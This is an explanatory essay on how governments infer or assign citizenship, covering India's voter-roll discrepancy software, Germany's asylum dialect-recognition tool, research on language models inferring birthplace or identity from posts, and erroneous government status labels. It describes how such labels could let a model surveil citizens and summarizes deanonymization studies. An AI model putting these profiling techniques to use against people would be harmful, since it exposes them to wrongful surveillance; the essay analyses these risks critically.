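India's next big check was less strict at first. In June 2025 the Election Commission announced a Special Intensive Revision of the electoral rolls. After a first round in Bihar, it let voters in 12 other states and territories skip the required documents if they could link themselves or a relative to a roll from about 2002. The chief election commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, said the burden of proof "was shifting from the citizens to the database," according to The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists.

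Weeks before the draft rolls came out, the Commission switched on software that looked for "logical discrepancies" among voters who had already made this link. It flagged a voter if:

- more than six people had linked themselves to the same ancestor;
- the age gap with a parent was implausible, for example under 15 years;
- a grandparent was less than 40 years older;
- a relative's name didn't match the old roll;
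- the voter's recorded gender didn't fit.

Hindustan Times' *Top court flags ‘logical discrepancy’ in West Bengal voter roll revision* gives a slightly different list, which adds people over 45 who were missing from the 2002 roll.

The first rule could expose a group of strangers who had all claimed the same real voter as an ancestor. It would also flag an honest family if a man's three sons and six grandchildren all cited him.

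Names also caused problems in West Bengal, where the software converted the old rolls from Bengali script into English before comparing them. The Reporters' Collective found that when members of the Oraon community spelled their surname "Xalxo", the software produced "Khalkho", and that it failed to match people who had shortened "Mohammed" to "Md". Nobody had properly tested the conversion. One senior official said he didn't know whether it was 95 percent accurate or 60 percent.

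In mid-December the software flagged 13.1 million voters in West Bengal, 17 percent of the total, and 23.5 million in Madhya Pradesh, 41 percent. The Reporters' Collective found that officials elsewhere gave up trying to check every flagged voter. In West Bengal the Commission sent notices for hearings. It told the Supreme Court that local officers signed these only "after application of mind," but one officer in Kolkata described signing 4,000 a day, or about one every seven seconds in an eight-hour day.

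Officials settled roughly half of the cases. In February 2026 the Supreme Court gave the remaining 6 million to about 700 judges, who finished in six weeks. Each judge had some 8,600 cases, or about 200 a day without a day off. Hindustan Times' *In 7k WB booths, all cleared voters face EC exclusion plea* reports the results. The numbers of people restored come from The Indian Express' *Until mid-May, barely 6,000 appeals cleared by Bengal SIR tribunals* and National Herald's *Bengal* (2026). National Herald is linked to the opposition Congress party, and its article quotes an official reply to one of the party's MPs.

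| Stage in West Bengal | Voters |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the software in December 2025 | 13.1 million |
| Sent to the judges | 6 million |
| Approved by the judges | About 3.3 million |
| Removed by the judges | 2.7 million |
| Restored on appeal in time for the April election | 1,607 |
| Restored on appeal by 7 August | 75,339 |

About four out of five of the software's flags were false, even if every removal is counted as correct. Many of the removals were also wrong. By 7 August, the appeal tribunals had decided about 82,000 cases and restored the voter in 91 percent of them.

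Those 82,000 were about 2 percent of the appeals, and they weren't a random sample. Some people got early hearings because a court ordered them, and voters with strong documents may have appealed first. So 91 percent is probably too high for the rest. At least 75,339 removals were wrong, just under 3 percent of the total, and the true share could be anywhere between that and 91 percent. One tribunal restored all 1,717 voters whose appeals it decided before the election, according to The Indian Express' *Judge who quit Bengal SIR tribunal cleared more voters than EC added*. That is more than the 1,607 voters the Commission said it had put back on the roll from all 19 tribunals.

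Mohtab Sheikh, a Congress candidate who had lost his place on the roll because of his father's name, was among those restored. Business Standard's *Tribunal orders Cong candidate's name to be restored in final roll* reported that he showed the tribunal a passport and a driving licence, and that it found a "data inconsistency" about his father was no reason to exclude him. He went on to win his seat. Most people in his position had no party lawyer and no nomination deadline to make a court act quickly. In his district of Murshidabad and neighbouring Malda, voters and officials had filed 1.16 million appeals by mid-May, and the tribunals had decided 297.

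Election officials have also appealed against 1.6 million of the voters the judges approved, about half. In 7,335 polling areas, they have challenged every approved voter. A senior Commission official called the appeals "just a technicality" and said that an appeal didn't make anyone ineligible.

The Supreme Court has not yet decided whether the Commission may use logical discrepancies. On 28 October 2026 Justice Joymalya Bagchi said that the Court had allowed them in West Bengal only as an "interim arrangement", according to National Herald's *‘Logical discrepancies’ not upheld yet by Supreme Court*.

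### What the burden of proof does

Suppose a district has 950 citizens and 50 foreigners. Ninety-five of the citizens, like Rahima, have no document linking them to an old roll. Forty of the foreigners also lack one, and the other 10 have convincing forgeries. The state has solid evidence against 15 of the foreigners.

| | The person must prove citizenship | The state must prove foreignness |
|---|---|---|
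| Citizens treated as foreign | 95 | 0 |
| Foreigners treated as citizens | 10 | 35 |

The people and papers are the same in both columns, but the default differs, and it determines whether the 95 citizens keep their status. When the person must prove citizenship, precision is also poor, because only 40 of the 135 people treated as foreign are foreign.

Indian law also puts the burden of proof on the person in the Foreigners Tribunals. A sensible argument for this is that people usually know where they were born and who their parents are, while a government can hardly prove that someone was not born in any of its villages. If the state had to prove everything, an illegal migrant could win by saying nothing. But Rahima can know who her father was without being able to document it, and the foreigners with forged documents pass the test. The argument is better suited to someone against whom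 the state already has real evidence than to 33 million people at once.

The revision of the rolls seemed to follow that more moderate rule, since a voter linked to the 2002 roll kept her place unless something looked wrong. But something as small as a different spelling of a surname could move the burden of proof back to the voter in West Bengal, while a voter flagged for the same reason in Madhya Pradesh might never hear about it.

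The NSA's 2009 procedures presumed that people inside the United States were protected and people abroad were not. In Assam, living in the country created no such presumption, and Rahima had to prove her status even though she was born in the state. An elderly voter in Utah with equally poor papers might receive a ballot with only the federal races on it, but Rahima could lose her citizenship. If a tribunal declares that she isn't Indian and Bangladesh doesn't recognise her as a citizen either, she is stateless.

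Hamida Begum's case shows what can happen to someone declared a foreigner, whatever her true nationality. A tribunal ruled against her in December 2018, before the register was finished. She spent three years in detention, got bail and reported regularly to the police, who took her back into custody on one of those visits. On 10 November 2026 the Gauhati High Court refused to release her because she had no appeals left and the state was considering her expulsion, according to India Today NE's *Over 1.16 lakh declared foreign nationals yet to be apprehended in Assam* (2026). The judges complained that Assam had yet to catch and expel another 116,946 people whom tribunals had declared foreign. Even if the state catches them, it can't lawfully deport them until another country agrees to take them.

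## Inferring origin from speech and writing

Rahima had no document linking her to her father, and many people who seek asylum in Germany arrive with no documents. Since 2017 the country's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has recorded such applicants speaking and used software to estimate where they come from. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can make similar estimates from what a person has written. An agency could use either method on people it has no records of. But both methods estimate where someone lives or grew up, and that person may be a citizen of a different country.

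### How BAMF scores a voice

BAMF introduced the software after the large influx of asylum seekers in 2015 and 2016, and after a scandal that the Sussex Centre for Migration Research recounts. Franco A., a German citizen and far-right extremist, had pretended to be Syrian, and BAMF staff had mistaken him for a foreigner and granted him protection.

BAMF's *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, a manual for its staff, lets them ask for a speech sample if an applicant has no valid passport or if they doubt the applicant's papers or story. Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026), an article by Juliane Beck, describes what happens next:

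1. A BAMF employee calls an internal number, and the applicant spends two or three minutes describing a picture over the phone in their mother tongue.
2. The software measures how the applicant pronounces sounds, how often each sound occurs and how the sentences are built.
3. It compares these measurements with a statistical model of each dialect.
4. It returns percentages, such as 85 percent Gulf Arabic, 10 percent Levantine and 5 percent Maghrebi.
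5. BAMF compares the likeliest dialect with the region the applicant claims to come from, and the result goes into the file before the asylum hearing.

The software covers five Arabic dialects (Maghrebi, Levantine, Egyptian, Iraqi and Gulf), plus Dari and Farsi. BAMF added Pashto in July 2022 and dropped it nine months later. The amount of training data varies widely, with 6,680 recordings for Levantine Arabic but only 614 for Dari, according to *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, the German federal government's August 2022 answer to parliament. Most of the recordings came from the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software* reports that the consortium's director, Mark Liberman, was sceptical about training a machine to tell spoken Farsi, Dari and Pashto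 apart.

### The accuracy figures given to parliament

Opposition members of parliament have repeatedly asked how often the software is wrong. The German government (Bundesregierung) put the error rate at about 20 percent in *Einsatz von Akzenterkennungssoftware durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2017) and the success rate at about 85 percent in *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2018). The latest of its four answers, *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, dates from November 2023.

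| Date of answer | Arabic dialects recognised correctly | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | About 80% | Not covered |
| December 2018 | About 85%, and over 90% for Levantine | Not covered |
| August 2022 | About 80% from 2017 to 2020, then about 85% | Dari and Farsi 73%, Pashto 78% |
| November 2023 | About 87% | No figure given |

The government's answers of 2018 and 2022 contradict each other about 2018, and it did not explain why. In 2018 it said that BAMF measured the software's success on several hundred recordings that language experts had checked and that were not part of the model. This is a sensible method, but BAMF was testing its own product. The government had planned for outside researchers to study the software in 2018. Verfassungsblog reported that a technical university in Nuremberg evaluated it in 2024, but that nobody had published the results by June 2026.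 At that time, BAMF claimed a recognition rate of up to 85 percent.

In its later answers, the government denied that the software had an "error rate", arguing that its results were only hints about an applicant's origin. Officers still need to know how often those hints are wrong.

Officers also note whether each result supports what the applicant said. In 2021, 22.5 percent of results did not. This isn't the share of applicants who lied, because the software can also be wrong about people who tell the truth. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 applicants tell the truth about their origin. If the software gets 15 percent of them wrong, and every mistake conflicts with the applicant's story, 135 truthful people get a conflicting result. If 90 of the 100 who lie also get one, the total is 225, which matches the government's figure, and 60 percent of those 225 people told the truth. The real proportions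 are unknown, but an officer who treated every conflicting result as proof of a lie could be wrong more often than right.

The average also hides large differences between nationalities. In the first half of 2022, the software failed to support the claimed origin of 3 percent of Moroccans, 71 percent of Sudanese and 72 percent of Yemenis. None of its five Arabic models is specifically Sudanese or Yemeni. The figure for Yemenis had been 9 percent the year before. A sudden rise in lying could explain the change, but so could a change in the software or in how officers recorded results, and the 2022 figures cover fewer than 200 Yemeni samples.

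The 2018 answer shows a similar pattern between offices. In Heidelberg the software's results contradicted 2 of 354 applicants, and in Eisenhüttenstadt 61 of 112. Half of the samples in Eisenhüttenstadt came from people who said they were from Sudan or Chad, compared with almost none in Heidelberg. The most likely explanation is that the software did badly on kinds of Arabic it had no model for.

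### What officers do with the result

The government says a result proves nothing and only helps officers ask better questions at the hearing, where applicants can dispute it. If serious doubts remain, BAMF can commission a report from a linguist, who works from a new recording. In 2017 the government said such a report carried more weight than the software's result, but that BAMF did not automatically order one when that result conflicted with an applicant's account.

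The government's 2018 account suggests that the software had more influence. It said that dialect was often the only evidence of origin besides the applicant's word, and that the software had made many of the more expensive expert reports unnecessary. If so, the software sometimes replaced stronger evidence. When asked how many applicants BAMF had rejected after the software contradicted their stated origin, the government said it did not know.

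According to Verfassungsblog, BAMF doesn't specifically train its staff about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too much. Applicants can't find out how the software analysed their speech or how much the result counted, so the result is hard to challenge in court. No case about the software was pending in June 2026.

BAMF used the software on about 9,900 samples in 2020, 29,600 in 2022 and 22,900 in the first half of 2023. Germany is still the only country that uses such a system routinely. Elsewhere in Europe, human linguists generally do this work, according to EuroMeSCo (2025). BAMF has been planning a pilot project with several other countries to exchange and analyse recordings.

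### Names and native languages

BAMF also has software that transcribes Arabic names and estimates where they come from, using data on about a billion names. In the first half of 2023, its results supported the applicant in 24 percent of cases and failed to in 27 percent. In the other 49 percent, the software gave no hint of origin or officers couldn't verify the hint. About half of the usable results thus failed to support the applicant, while the dialect software failed to do so in only 19 percent of cases. Both programs mostly examined Arabic speakers without passports, so at least one was probably unreliable.

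Other classifiers cover the whole world. *Nationality Classification Using Name Embeddings* (Ye, Han, Hu and colleagues, 2017) describes one that sorts names into 39 groups, using the contact lists of 57 million people. People tend to write to others of similar background, so names that often appear together in contact lists probably share an origin. The groups are called nationalities, but a name mostly reflects ancestry. A woman who takes her husband's surname may move to a different group without changing her citizenship.

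Native-language identification infers a writer's first language from text. People who learn English as adults often carry over habits from their first language, such as leaving out articles or using a word that looks familiar but means something else. Researchers commonly test the method on TOEFL11, a collection of English exam essays written by native speakers of 11 languages. Zhang and Salle (2023), in *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 identified the right language for 91.7 percent of the test essays without special training. Random guessing would have been right about 9 percent of the time.

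The test contained only foreign learners of English, so it doesn't show how the model would classify an American who grew up speaking Spanish with her parents and English at school. Even a correct answer of "Spanish" would fit citizens of some twenty countries and millions of people born in the United States.

### What a language model can infer from posts

People also reveal their origin by what they write about. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic test of whether language models could pick up such clues. The researchers collected 520 real Reddit profiles, and human readers labelled eight personal attributes where they could, including location and place of birth. The researchers then asked several models to infer the same attributes from the comments.

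GPT-4 did best, and its first guess was right about 85 percent of the time across all attributes, about 86 percent for location and about 93 percent for place of birth. It could use clues that writers probably didn't realize they were giving. For example, when someone complained about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, the model inferred that they lived in Melbourne, where drivers turn right from the left-hand lane at some junctions. The researchers estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took far less time.

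GPT-4's 93 percent score covers only the Reddit users whose birthplace the human readers had been fairly sure of. Most people's posts probably never reveal where they were born, so the score doesn't apply to Reddit users in general. GPT-4's answers were also checked against the readers' judgements, which the users hadn't confirmed. On the other hand, GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model would probably do better on the same posts.

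Newer work tries to identify the writer rather than guess attributes such as origin. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) used language models to match anonymous accounts to real people or to other accounts by the same person. In the best result, the system found 68 percent of the true matches, and 90 percent of the matches it proposed were right. An agency that learned a writer's name this way could look the person up in government files. It would then face both wrong matches and the problems of SAVE, such as out-of-date records.

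### Why a perfect guess would not settle citizenship

Even if all of these systems were always right, they would identify something other than citizenship, as the table shows for a rule that protects American citizens.

| What the system estimates | A citizen it would make look foreign | A foreigner it would make look American |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect or native language | A naturalised American from Syria | A Canadian |
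| Current location | An American who has retired to Lisbon | A British student in Boston |
| Place of birth | A child born in Germany to American parents | Someone born in Ohio who has since given up US citizenship |
| Origin of a name | An American whose great-grandparents came from Japan | An Australian called Emily Johnson |

Place of birth is the closest proxy for citizenship, because almost everyone born in the United States is a citizen. But roughly half of the country's immigrants have naturalised, so a model that identified every resident's birthplace correctly would still misclassify about half of immigrants if it treated everyone born abroad as foreign.

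The children of immigrants have the opposite problem. A man born in Chicago to Mexican parents is a citizen by birth. A system that identified his birthplace would classify him correctly, but one that relied on his surname and the Spanish in his messages might classify him as a foreigner. Combining all the evidence could help him, but it would not help Claire, the dual national from Lyon, if she never wrote that she was born in Boston.

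An American citizen raised abroad by American parents is just as hard to recognise. If he grew up in Cairo and speaks Egyptian Arabic, BAMF's software could identify his dialect perfectly and still not show that he is American. People speak Levantine Arabic in both Syria and Lebanon, so recognising it can't show which country someone is a citizen of, or whether they are stateless. BAMF's *Dienstanweisung für das AVS*, another staff manual, restricts the software to determining someone's country or region of origin. Members of parliament pointed out in 2017 that origin and citizenship can differ.

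Language models have one advantage over the other systems because people sometimes write directly about their status, for example in an email about a naturalisation ceremony or an expiring American passport. An NSA analyst who reads only a sample of Claire's messages could miss such an email, but a model could search all of them. Searching them all might reduce exclusion errors more than any improvement in guessing birthplaces, but it would also be more intrusive than reading a sample.

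### When the right answer is "unknown"

A person's messages often contain no evidence of citizenship either way. A well-designed system would then return "unknown" instead of a guess, which researchers call abstention. The person's treatment then depends on the default, which under the NSA's 2009 rules was "foreign" for anyone who was abroad or whose location was unknown.

BAMF's software can give an answer of this kind, returning "other language" or "other dialect" when a speaker doesn't match any of its target languages. But the published statistics have only two categories, results that support the applicant and results that don't. An officer who records "other dialect" for a Sudanese applicant may therefore be treating the software's failure to identify his dialect as evidence against him. The figures for the name software are more informative because they have a third category for results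 without a usable hint.

Systems that return percentages should also be calibrated, meaning that results reported with 85 percent confidence are right about 85 percent of the time. The recognition rates given to parliament don't show whether BAMF's percentages are calibrated, because a system could identify dialects correctly 85 percent of the time while reporting 99 percent confidence in every result.

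Language models may not abstain when they should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim, Chaudhuri et al., 2025) tested 20 models on questions that had no known answer, left out necessary information or relied on false assumptions. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at it, by 24 percent on average. The questions weren't about people's nationality and newer models may behave differently, so the results don't measure how models would handle a citizens-only rule.

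*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because most tests give no points for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. The paper proposes penalising confident mistakes more than abstentions. The Reddit experiment had the same limitation, since it rewarded correct guesses about people whose posts gave enough evidence. A test for a citizens-only rule would also need to include many people whose posts gave no such evidence, and to penalise the model for labelling them anyway.

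Calibration alone would not protect Claire, because a well-calibrated model could be as confident as a careful analyst that she is foreign. An agency could avoid this mistake by making the model answer "unknown" unless it found direct evidence of someone's legal status, such as a passport or a naturalisation certificate. But few people mention these in ordinary messages, so the model would answer "unknown" for most of the people the agency wanted to sort.

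## When the government supplies the label

An agency that wants an AI model to apply a rule that protects only citizens can tell the model who is a citizen instead of letting it guess. Suppose an intelligence office gives a model a spreadsheet listing people's names, email addresses and legal status, and asks it to map their contacts. The model's instructions forbid this for U.S. persons, so it checks the status column, finds "non-U.S. person" in every row and starts work.

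When a government office labels someone a foreigner, it can lift a rule meant to restrain that same office. Police usually have to persuade a judge before they search a house, but an official can remove this protection by typing a few words into a spreadsheet, either deliberately or by mistake without noticing. The entry is the same in both cases, so the model can't distinguish them. OpenAI's March ban covers only intentional surveillance of Americans, so a wrong label could also serve as an excuse for surveilling them.

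The model also receives only a field in a record and cannot question anyone about it. Unless the agency adds more, the model has no information about who filled in the field, when, from what evidence or for what purpose. The label may be out of date or belong to someone else. An official may have entered it for an unrelated purpose, or the law behind it may have changed. All of these have happened in the United States since 2025.

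### Old labels and wrong addresses

Priya, the engineer in St. Louis, has an out-of-date label in her Social Security file. The real voter in Boone County who had registered at his naturalisation ceremony apparently had one too.

A label can also be correct but attached to the wrong person. In April 2025 the Department of Homeland Security emailed migrants who had entered the country on parole, a temporary permission to be there, to say it was ending their parole. "It is time for you to leave the United States," the email began. Some recipients were citizens. NBC Miami's *What to do if you're a US citizen* describes Nicole Micheroni, an immigration lawyer born in the United States, who at first thought the notice was for a client. *DHS Told Him to Leave the U.S. Immediately* (Chiusano, 2025) describes a Legal Aid lawyer who received the notice although he had been a citizen since he was eight.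 WPR's *‘The federal government will find you’* (2025) describes Tom Frantz, a retired college administrator in Wisconsin, who received two copies and took them for spam.

The department said that a migrant might have given the address of an American contact, in which case "notices may have been sent to unintended recipients." If so, the department may have been right about the migrant's status but had somebody else's address. This explanation is plausible for an immigration lawyer, since clients often put their lawyer's address on forms, but it's less clear how a retired college administrator got onto the list.

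The notices had no legal effect on citizens, and one lawyer in Philadelphia laughed and deleted his. The same mistake could do more harm in the intelligence office's spreadsheet. If the spreadsheet listed Micheroni's address as a parolee's, the model would map the contacts of an American lawyer, including her clients.

### Living people in the death file

The Social Security Administration keeps a file of dead people so that it can stop paying them benefits. Banks, state governments and many others use the file too. In April 2025 the agency added thousands of living immigrants to it.

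The SSA Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, confirmed the main facts in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden. Homeland Security had reported 6,231 people whose parole had ended, and the acting commissioner, Leland Dudek, directed the agency to act. The agency renamed the file the "ineligible master file," according to CBS News' *Trump administration invalidates Social Security numbers of immigrants*. But Latin Times' *6,300 Latino Immigrants Listed as ‘Dead’ by Trump Administration* (2025) reported that the file did not distinguish the dead from people who had lost their immigration status. A bank that checked one of these immigrants against the file would therefore have found them listed as dead.

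The most detailed account comes from Jeremiah Schofield, a former senior executive at the agency. Two Democratic senators released his disclosure with a letter demanding answers (Blumenthal and Warren, 2026). He says the more than 6,000 people all received the same date of death, 8 March 2025. Homeland Security's written request concerned convicted criminals and suspected terrorists, but it gave his office no evidence that the people on the list were either. Anyone the agency wrongly records as dead can lose access to bank accounts and health care, and must go to a Social Security office in person to prove they are alive. By 18 April nearly three dozen had done so, according to a Washington Post report summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead*.

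Schofield says that in late April, Homeland Security sent a second list, with 2.7 million names. His colleagues checked a random sample of 25 and found that the vast majority were citizens or permanent residents, and only two seemed to need further investigation. The sample is small, but if it was random, probably at least 70 percent of the people on the list, or about 1.9 million, had a similarly clear right to be in the country. Nobody has publicly explained why they were on it.

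Schofield also alleges that a Homeland Security official justified marking these people as dead by saying it would either ruin their lives so badly that they left the country or bring them to government offices where immigration officers could detain them. The inspector general doesn't address this allegation in the letter. The Social Security Administration has denied adding the second list to the file, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Social Security tried to assign fake death dates to 2.7M people*. The denial doesn't contradict Schofield, who says only that Homeland Security asked for the list to be added.

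A date of death can remove a person's protection in the same way a citizenship label can. Schofield points out in the disclosure that the dead have no rights under the Privacy Act, so a system that applied the act to the second list would have treated 2.7 million people as having no rights to protect. The episode also shows that officials may fill in a field for its effect on other computer systems, which cannot detect that motive.

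The agency removed the false death records in early June 2025. Later that month it gave the same people a special indicator, which means someone may have received their number properly but has no current immigration status. This label is much better because it describes what the government actually claims about them. It would still become outdated for anyone who regained legal status.

### When the law or a court changes the label

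On the day he took office in January 2025, President Trump signed an order that denied citizenship to some children born in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026) explains that the order applied if the father was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident and the mother was in the country unlawfully or only temporarily. It barred federal agencies from issuing documents that recognised these children's citizenship, or accepting such documents from a state. The order applied "on a prospective basis only," according to the question presented in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Barbara* (2025).

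Several federal courts blocked the order, and the Supreme Court struck it down on 30 June 2026. Five justices held that the order violated the Constitution, while Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result because he thought the order violated an immigration statute. The majority's ruling makes the label more stable than Kavanaugh's reasoning would, because narrowing birthright citizenship would take a constitutional amendment rather than a new law from Congress.

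Suppose Sofia was born in Houston in April 2025 to parents on tourist visas. A federal database that followed the order would have labelled her foreign, even though it had her birthplace, birth date and parents' status right. *Supreme Court strikes down Trump’s birthright citizenship executive order in landmark decision* (Bomboy, 2026) quotes the Court's holding that such children are "citizens at birth." Sofia's label would therefore have been wrong from the start, unlike Priya's, which was right for ten years. A developer who corrected the rule only for future births would leave Sofia mislabelled.

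The government may also ask a court to take citizenship away from someone who obtained it by fraud or misrepresentation, a process called denaturalisation. The Justice Department (2026) announced that it had filed 40 such cases between 21 August and 2 October 2026. It had already filed at least 89 between the president's inauguration and the end of July, and a batch of 25 that ended on 3 August, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump DOJ Allegedly Targets Citizens Who 'Angered the Government'* (2026). Earlier administrations had averaged fewer than ten a year. According to CBS News' *U.S. planning aggressive expansion of denaturalization push*, an official expected more than 250 cases by October. The reported filings total about 150, so the department may have fallen well short, although it could have filed cases that were not reported.

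A defendant in a denaturalization lawsuit is still a citizen until the government wins in federal court. The government has to prove its claim, including that the person would not have become a citizen if officials had known the truth. An official who changes the person's label to "foreigner" on the day of filing therefore makes an exclusion error. After a final judgment for the government, "foreigner" is correct, and a system that still labels the person a citizen makes an inclusion error.

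Cassandra Burke Robertson, a law professor, calls the campaign a "political tool" and says the administration has talked about pursuing people whose statements angered the government. If she is right, the government could use the courts to change a critic's legal status, not just the record of it, though it would still have to convince a judge, which is much harder than editing a database.

### Checking the label

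A developer could respond to a government label in several ways. Social Security staff faced similar choices when they received Homeland Security's lists, and Schofield describes how some of those choices worked out. Most of the developer's options are harder on a classified network, because it is cut off from public sources and only people with security clearances can see what happens on it.

The simplest policy is to accept the government's label. This requires nothing extra on a classified network and leaves responsibility with the agency, but it detects no errors. According to Schofield, his office was still looking for a legal way to respond to the first list when somebody in the chief information officer's department entered the deaths anyway.

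A stricter developer could have the model reject the label "non-U.S. person" until it is told who decided this, when, and from which document. Social Security rules similarly call for evidence of a death, such as a certified public record or a statement from a funeral director or doctor. Schofield's office refused the first list because it came with no such evidence.

A source and date would show immediately that Priya's code was old, but they wouldn't reveal a recent mistake or a source that an official had invented. They would also be awkward to provide on a classified network, because an analyst may know a target's nationality from an informant whose existence is secret even from close colleagues. A reviewer could confirm that the source exists without naming it. The model would then be relying on a second official's word, which is still an improvement if the reviewer's office gains nothing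 from the label.

The model could also look for evidence that contradicts the label. The table compares what it might find with what a source and date would show.

| Wrong label | What a source and date would show | What might contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Priya is foreign | The entry dates from before her naturalisation | An email about her citizenship ceremony |
| Micheroni's address belongs to a parolee | A migrant gave it as a contact address | Years of messages from a law office |
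| An immigrant is dead | No proof of death | Wages earned the following month |
| Sofia is foreign | The entry relies on an order that the Supreme Court struck down | Nothing, because the facts of her birth are correct |

People who check records for contradictions find only the kinds they look for. Before the first list went into the death file, staff checked identities by comparing names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. They found about 40 discrepancies among some 6,000 people, a failure rate below 1 percent, yet nobody had evidence that anyone on the list had died. Six thousand deaths on a single day should have been a stronger warning than the discrepancies.

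This option also misses people like Claire, the dual national from Lyon, whose messages contain no sign that she is American. The model couldn't search public sites for her birthplace from a classified network, so the agency would have to copy more records onto it or let the model read more of her messages. Either would make the system more intrusive for everyone it checks.

### Limiting the damage

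If nobody can verify a label, the model could treat the person's status as unknown and protect the person until someone checks. Schofield's colleagues proposed a similar approach for the 2.7 million names, using a code that would have sent people to a Social Security office to sort out a possible problem without recording them as dead. This would have made mistakes less harmful, though it wouldn't have detected them. How much less harmful would have depended on what happened at the office. Schofield says the Homeland Security official wanted staff to refer these people to Immigration and Customs Enforcement instead of the immigration-benefits agency that usually handled such problems.

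Treating unverified people as unknown doesn't protect anyone whose label has passed a faulty check. It could also stop much of an intelligence agency's lawful work, because few foreigners abroad have a document proving that they are not American. Analysts who needed results would be tempted to mark labels as verified without checking them, much as an election officer in Kolkata signed 4,000 hearing notices a day.

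Logging every decision for an outside auditor doesn't stop anything at the time, but it could reveal a pattern that no single entry shows, such as an office that often changes people from American to foreign an hour before it searches their messages. In the death-file case, the audit trail was poor. Staff sent the discrepancies, about 40 of them, to an official at Homeland Security and never learned what happened to them. Wyden asked for an investigation on 30 April 2025. The inspector general's office replied in August, mostly repeating what the agency had told it, and planned no further audit of the matter.

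An auditor needs independent records, such as passport files, because a log of labels doesn't show which ones are wrong. On a classified network, the log would also be a list of intelligence targets, so the auditor would need secure storage and a clearance, and the government decides who gets one.

The most drastic option is to make the model refuse every task that depends on a person's citizenship. A refusal prevents a wrong label from doing harm through that model, although it doesn't detect the error. But an analyst could ask for the same map of contacts without mentioning anyone's status, and the model might not detect that the rule applied. The agency could also use another system. When Schofield's office refused to enter the first list, another office entered it, and the Pentagon replaced Anthropic within a day. Refusal would also end lawful foreign-intelligence work that even Anthropic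 supported, and on a classified network the agency might have no other approved model ready.

### The case for deferring to the government

A developer has good reasons to accept the government's label. The state keeps the naturalisation files and issues the passports, while a model must infer citizenship from weaker evidence, such as birthplace or language. Citizenship is also a legal status, which in a democracy legislatures and courts should define, not an AI company. A model that could overrule official labels might classify Priya as foreign because she writes to her parents in Hindi, although her passport shows that she is a citizen.

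Others can also correct officials. The Supreme Court struck down the birthright order, and a judge blocked the narrower order of August 2026. Denaturalisation needs a court's approval. When agencies use records to make decisions about people, the Privacy Act requires them to keep those records accurate, up to date and complete enough for the decisions to be fair. The Social Security Administration removed the false deaths after about two months.

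But these corrections depended on people knowing what had happened. Expectant parents could sue over the birthright order because the president had announced it. The immigrants marked as dead found out when they couldn't use their bank accounts, and the citizens told to leave the country had an email to show reporters. If a model on a classified network wrongly treats someone as foreign, that person gets no such warning. The mistake may never reach a court or an inspector, so the developer has more reason to check labels there than in systems whose results people can see.

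The argument for deferring to the government is strongest on what the law means, and much weaker on whether a particular record is reliable. A developer can accept the courts' definition of a citizen and still ask for the source and date of a label. It can also limit how the model responds to evidence that a label is wrong. If the model finds Priya's email about her citizenship ceremony, it could pause and ask an official to look up her naturalisation record. It should never change someone's label from "U.S. person" to "foreign" on its own, because a wrong guess could take away a protection that the government's records had given.

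This would produce some inclusion errors. A foreign arms dealer could write a few messages about renewing an American passport and be protected until somebody checked his citizenship. Usually that would delay the agency by a day or two, but if the dealer was about to move a shipment, the agency might lose track of him.

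## What error rates do to a citizens-only rule, in numbers

The number of people a system wrongly exposes or wrongly shields depends on both its accuracy and who was in the data.

### From an error rate to a number of people

Suppose a system examines N people and the base rate is p. Let a be the exclusion error rate among protected people, and b the inclusion error rate among everyone else.

There are N·p protected people, so the system wrongly labels N·p·a of them foreign. It also correctly labels N·(1 − p)·(1 − b) unprotected people foreign. Dividing the wrong "foreign" labels by all of them gives the share that are wrong, and N cancels out:

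wrong share = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b))

Precision is one minus this share. The table applies the formula to 10,000 people, with both error rates at 1 percent.

| Share protected | Protected people labelled foreign | Foreigners labelled foreign | Wrong share of "foreign" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 9,801 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 50 | 4,950 | 1% |
| 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 99% | 99 | 99 | 50% |

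The software has the same error rates in every row. In the last row, half its "foreign" labels are wrong because foreigners are rare, as they were on the voter rolls that SAVE checked.

### Base rates at home and abroad

The United States had 340.1 million residents in 2024, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *Frequently Requested Statistics on Immigrants and Immigration in the United States*. Of the 50.2 million immigrants, 25.8 million had naturalised. That left 24.4 million non-citizens, so about 93 percent of residents were citizens. Citizens and the country's 12.8 million green-card holders, together called U.S. persons, make up about 97 percent of residents. The other 11.6 million are visa holders, undocumented residents and others without a green card. That figure is calculated by subtraction because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, the Census Bureau does not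 ask whether an immigrant has permission to be in the country.

With both error rates at 1 percent, 12 percent of "foreign" labels would be wrong under a rule protecting only citizens, and 22 percent under a rule protecting all U.S. persons. The share is higher under the wider rule only because fewer people are actually unprotected.

The share of residents who are citizens also varies within the country. In one Florida congressional district, 55.4 percent of residents were born abroad without US citizenship, compared with 2.3 percent in West Virginia. If about half of the immigrants in both places have naturalised, as they have nationally, roughly 73 percent of the Florida district's residents are citizens and 99 percent of West Virginia's. The same software would get about 3 percent of its "foreign" labels wrong in the Florida district and nearly half in West Virginia.

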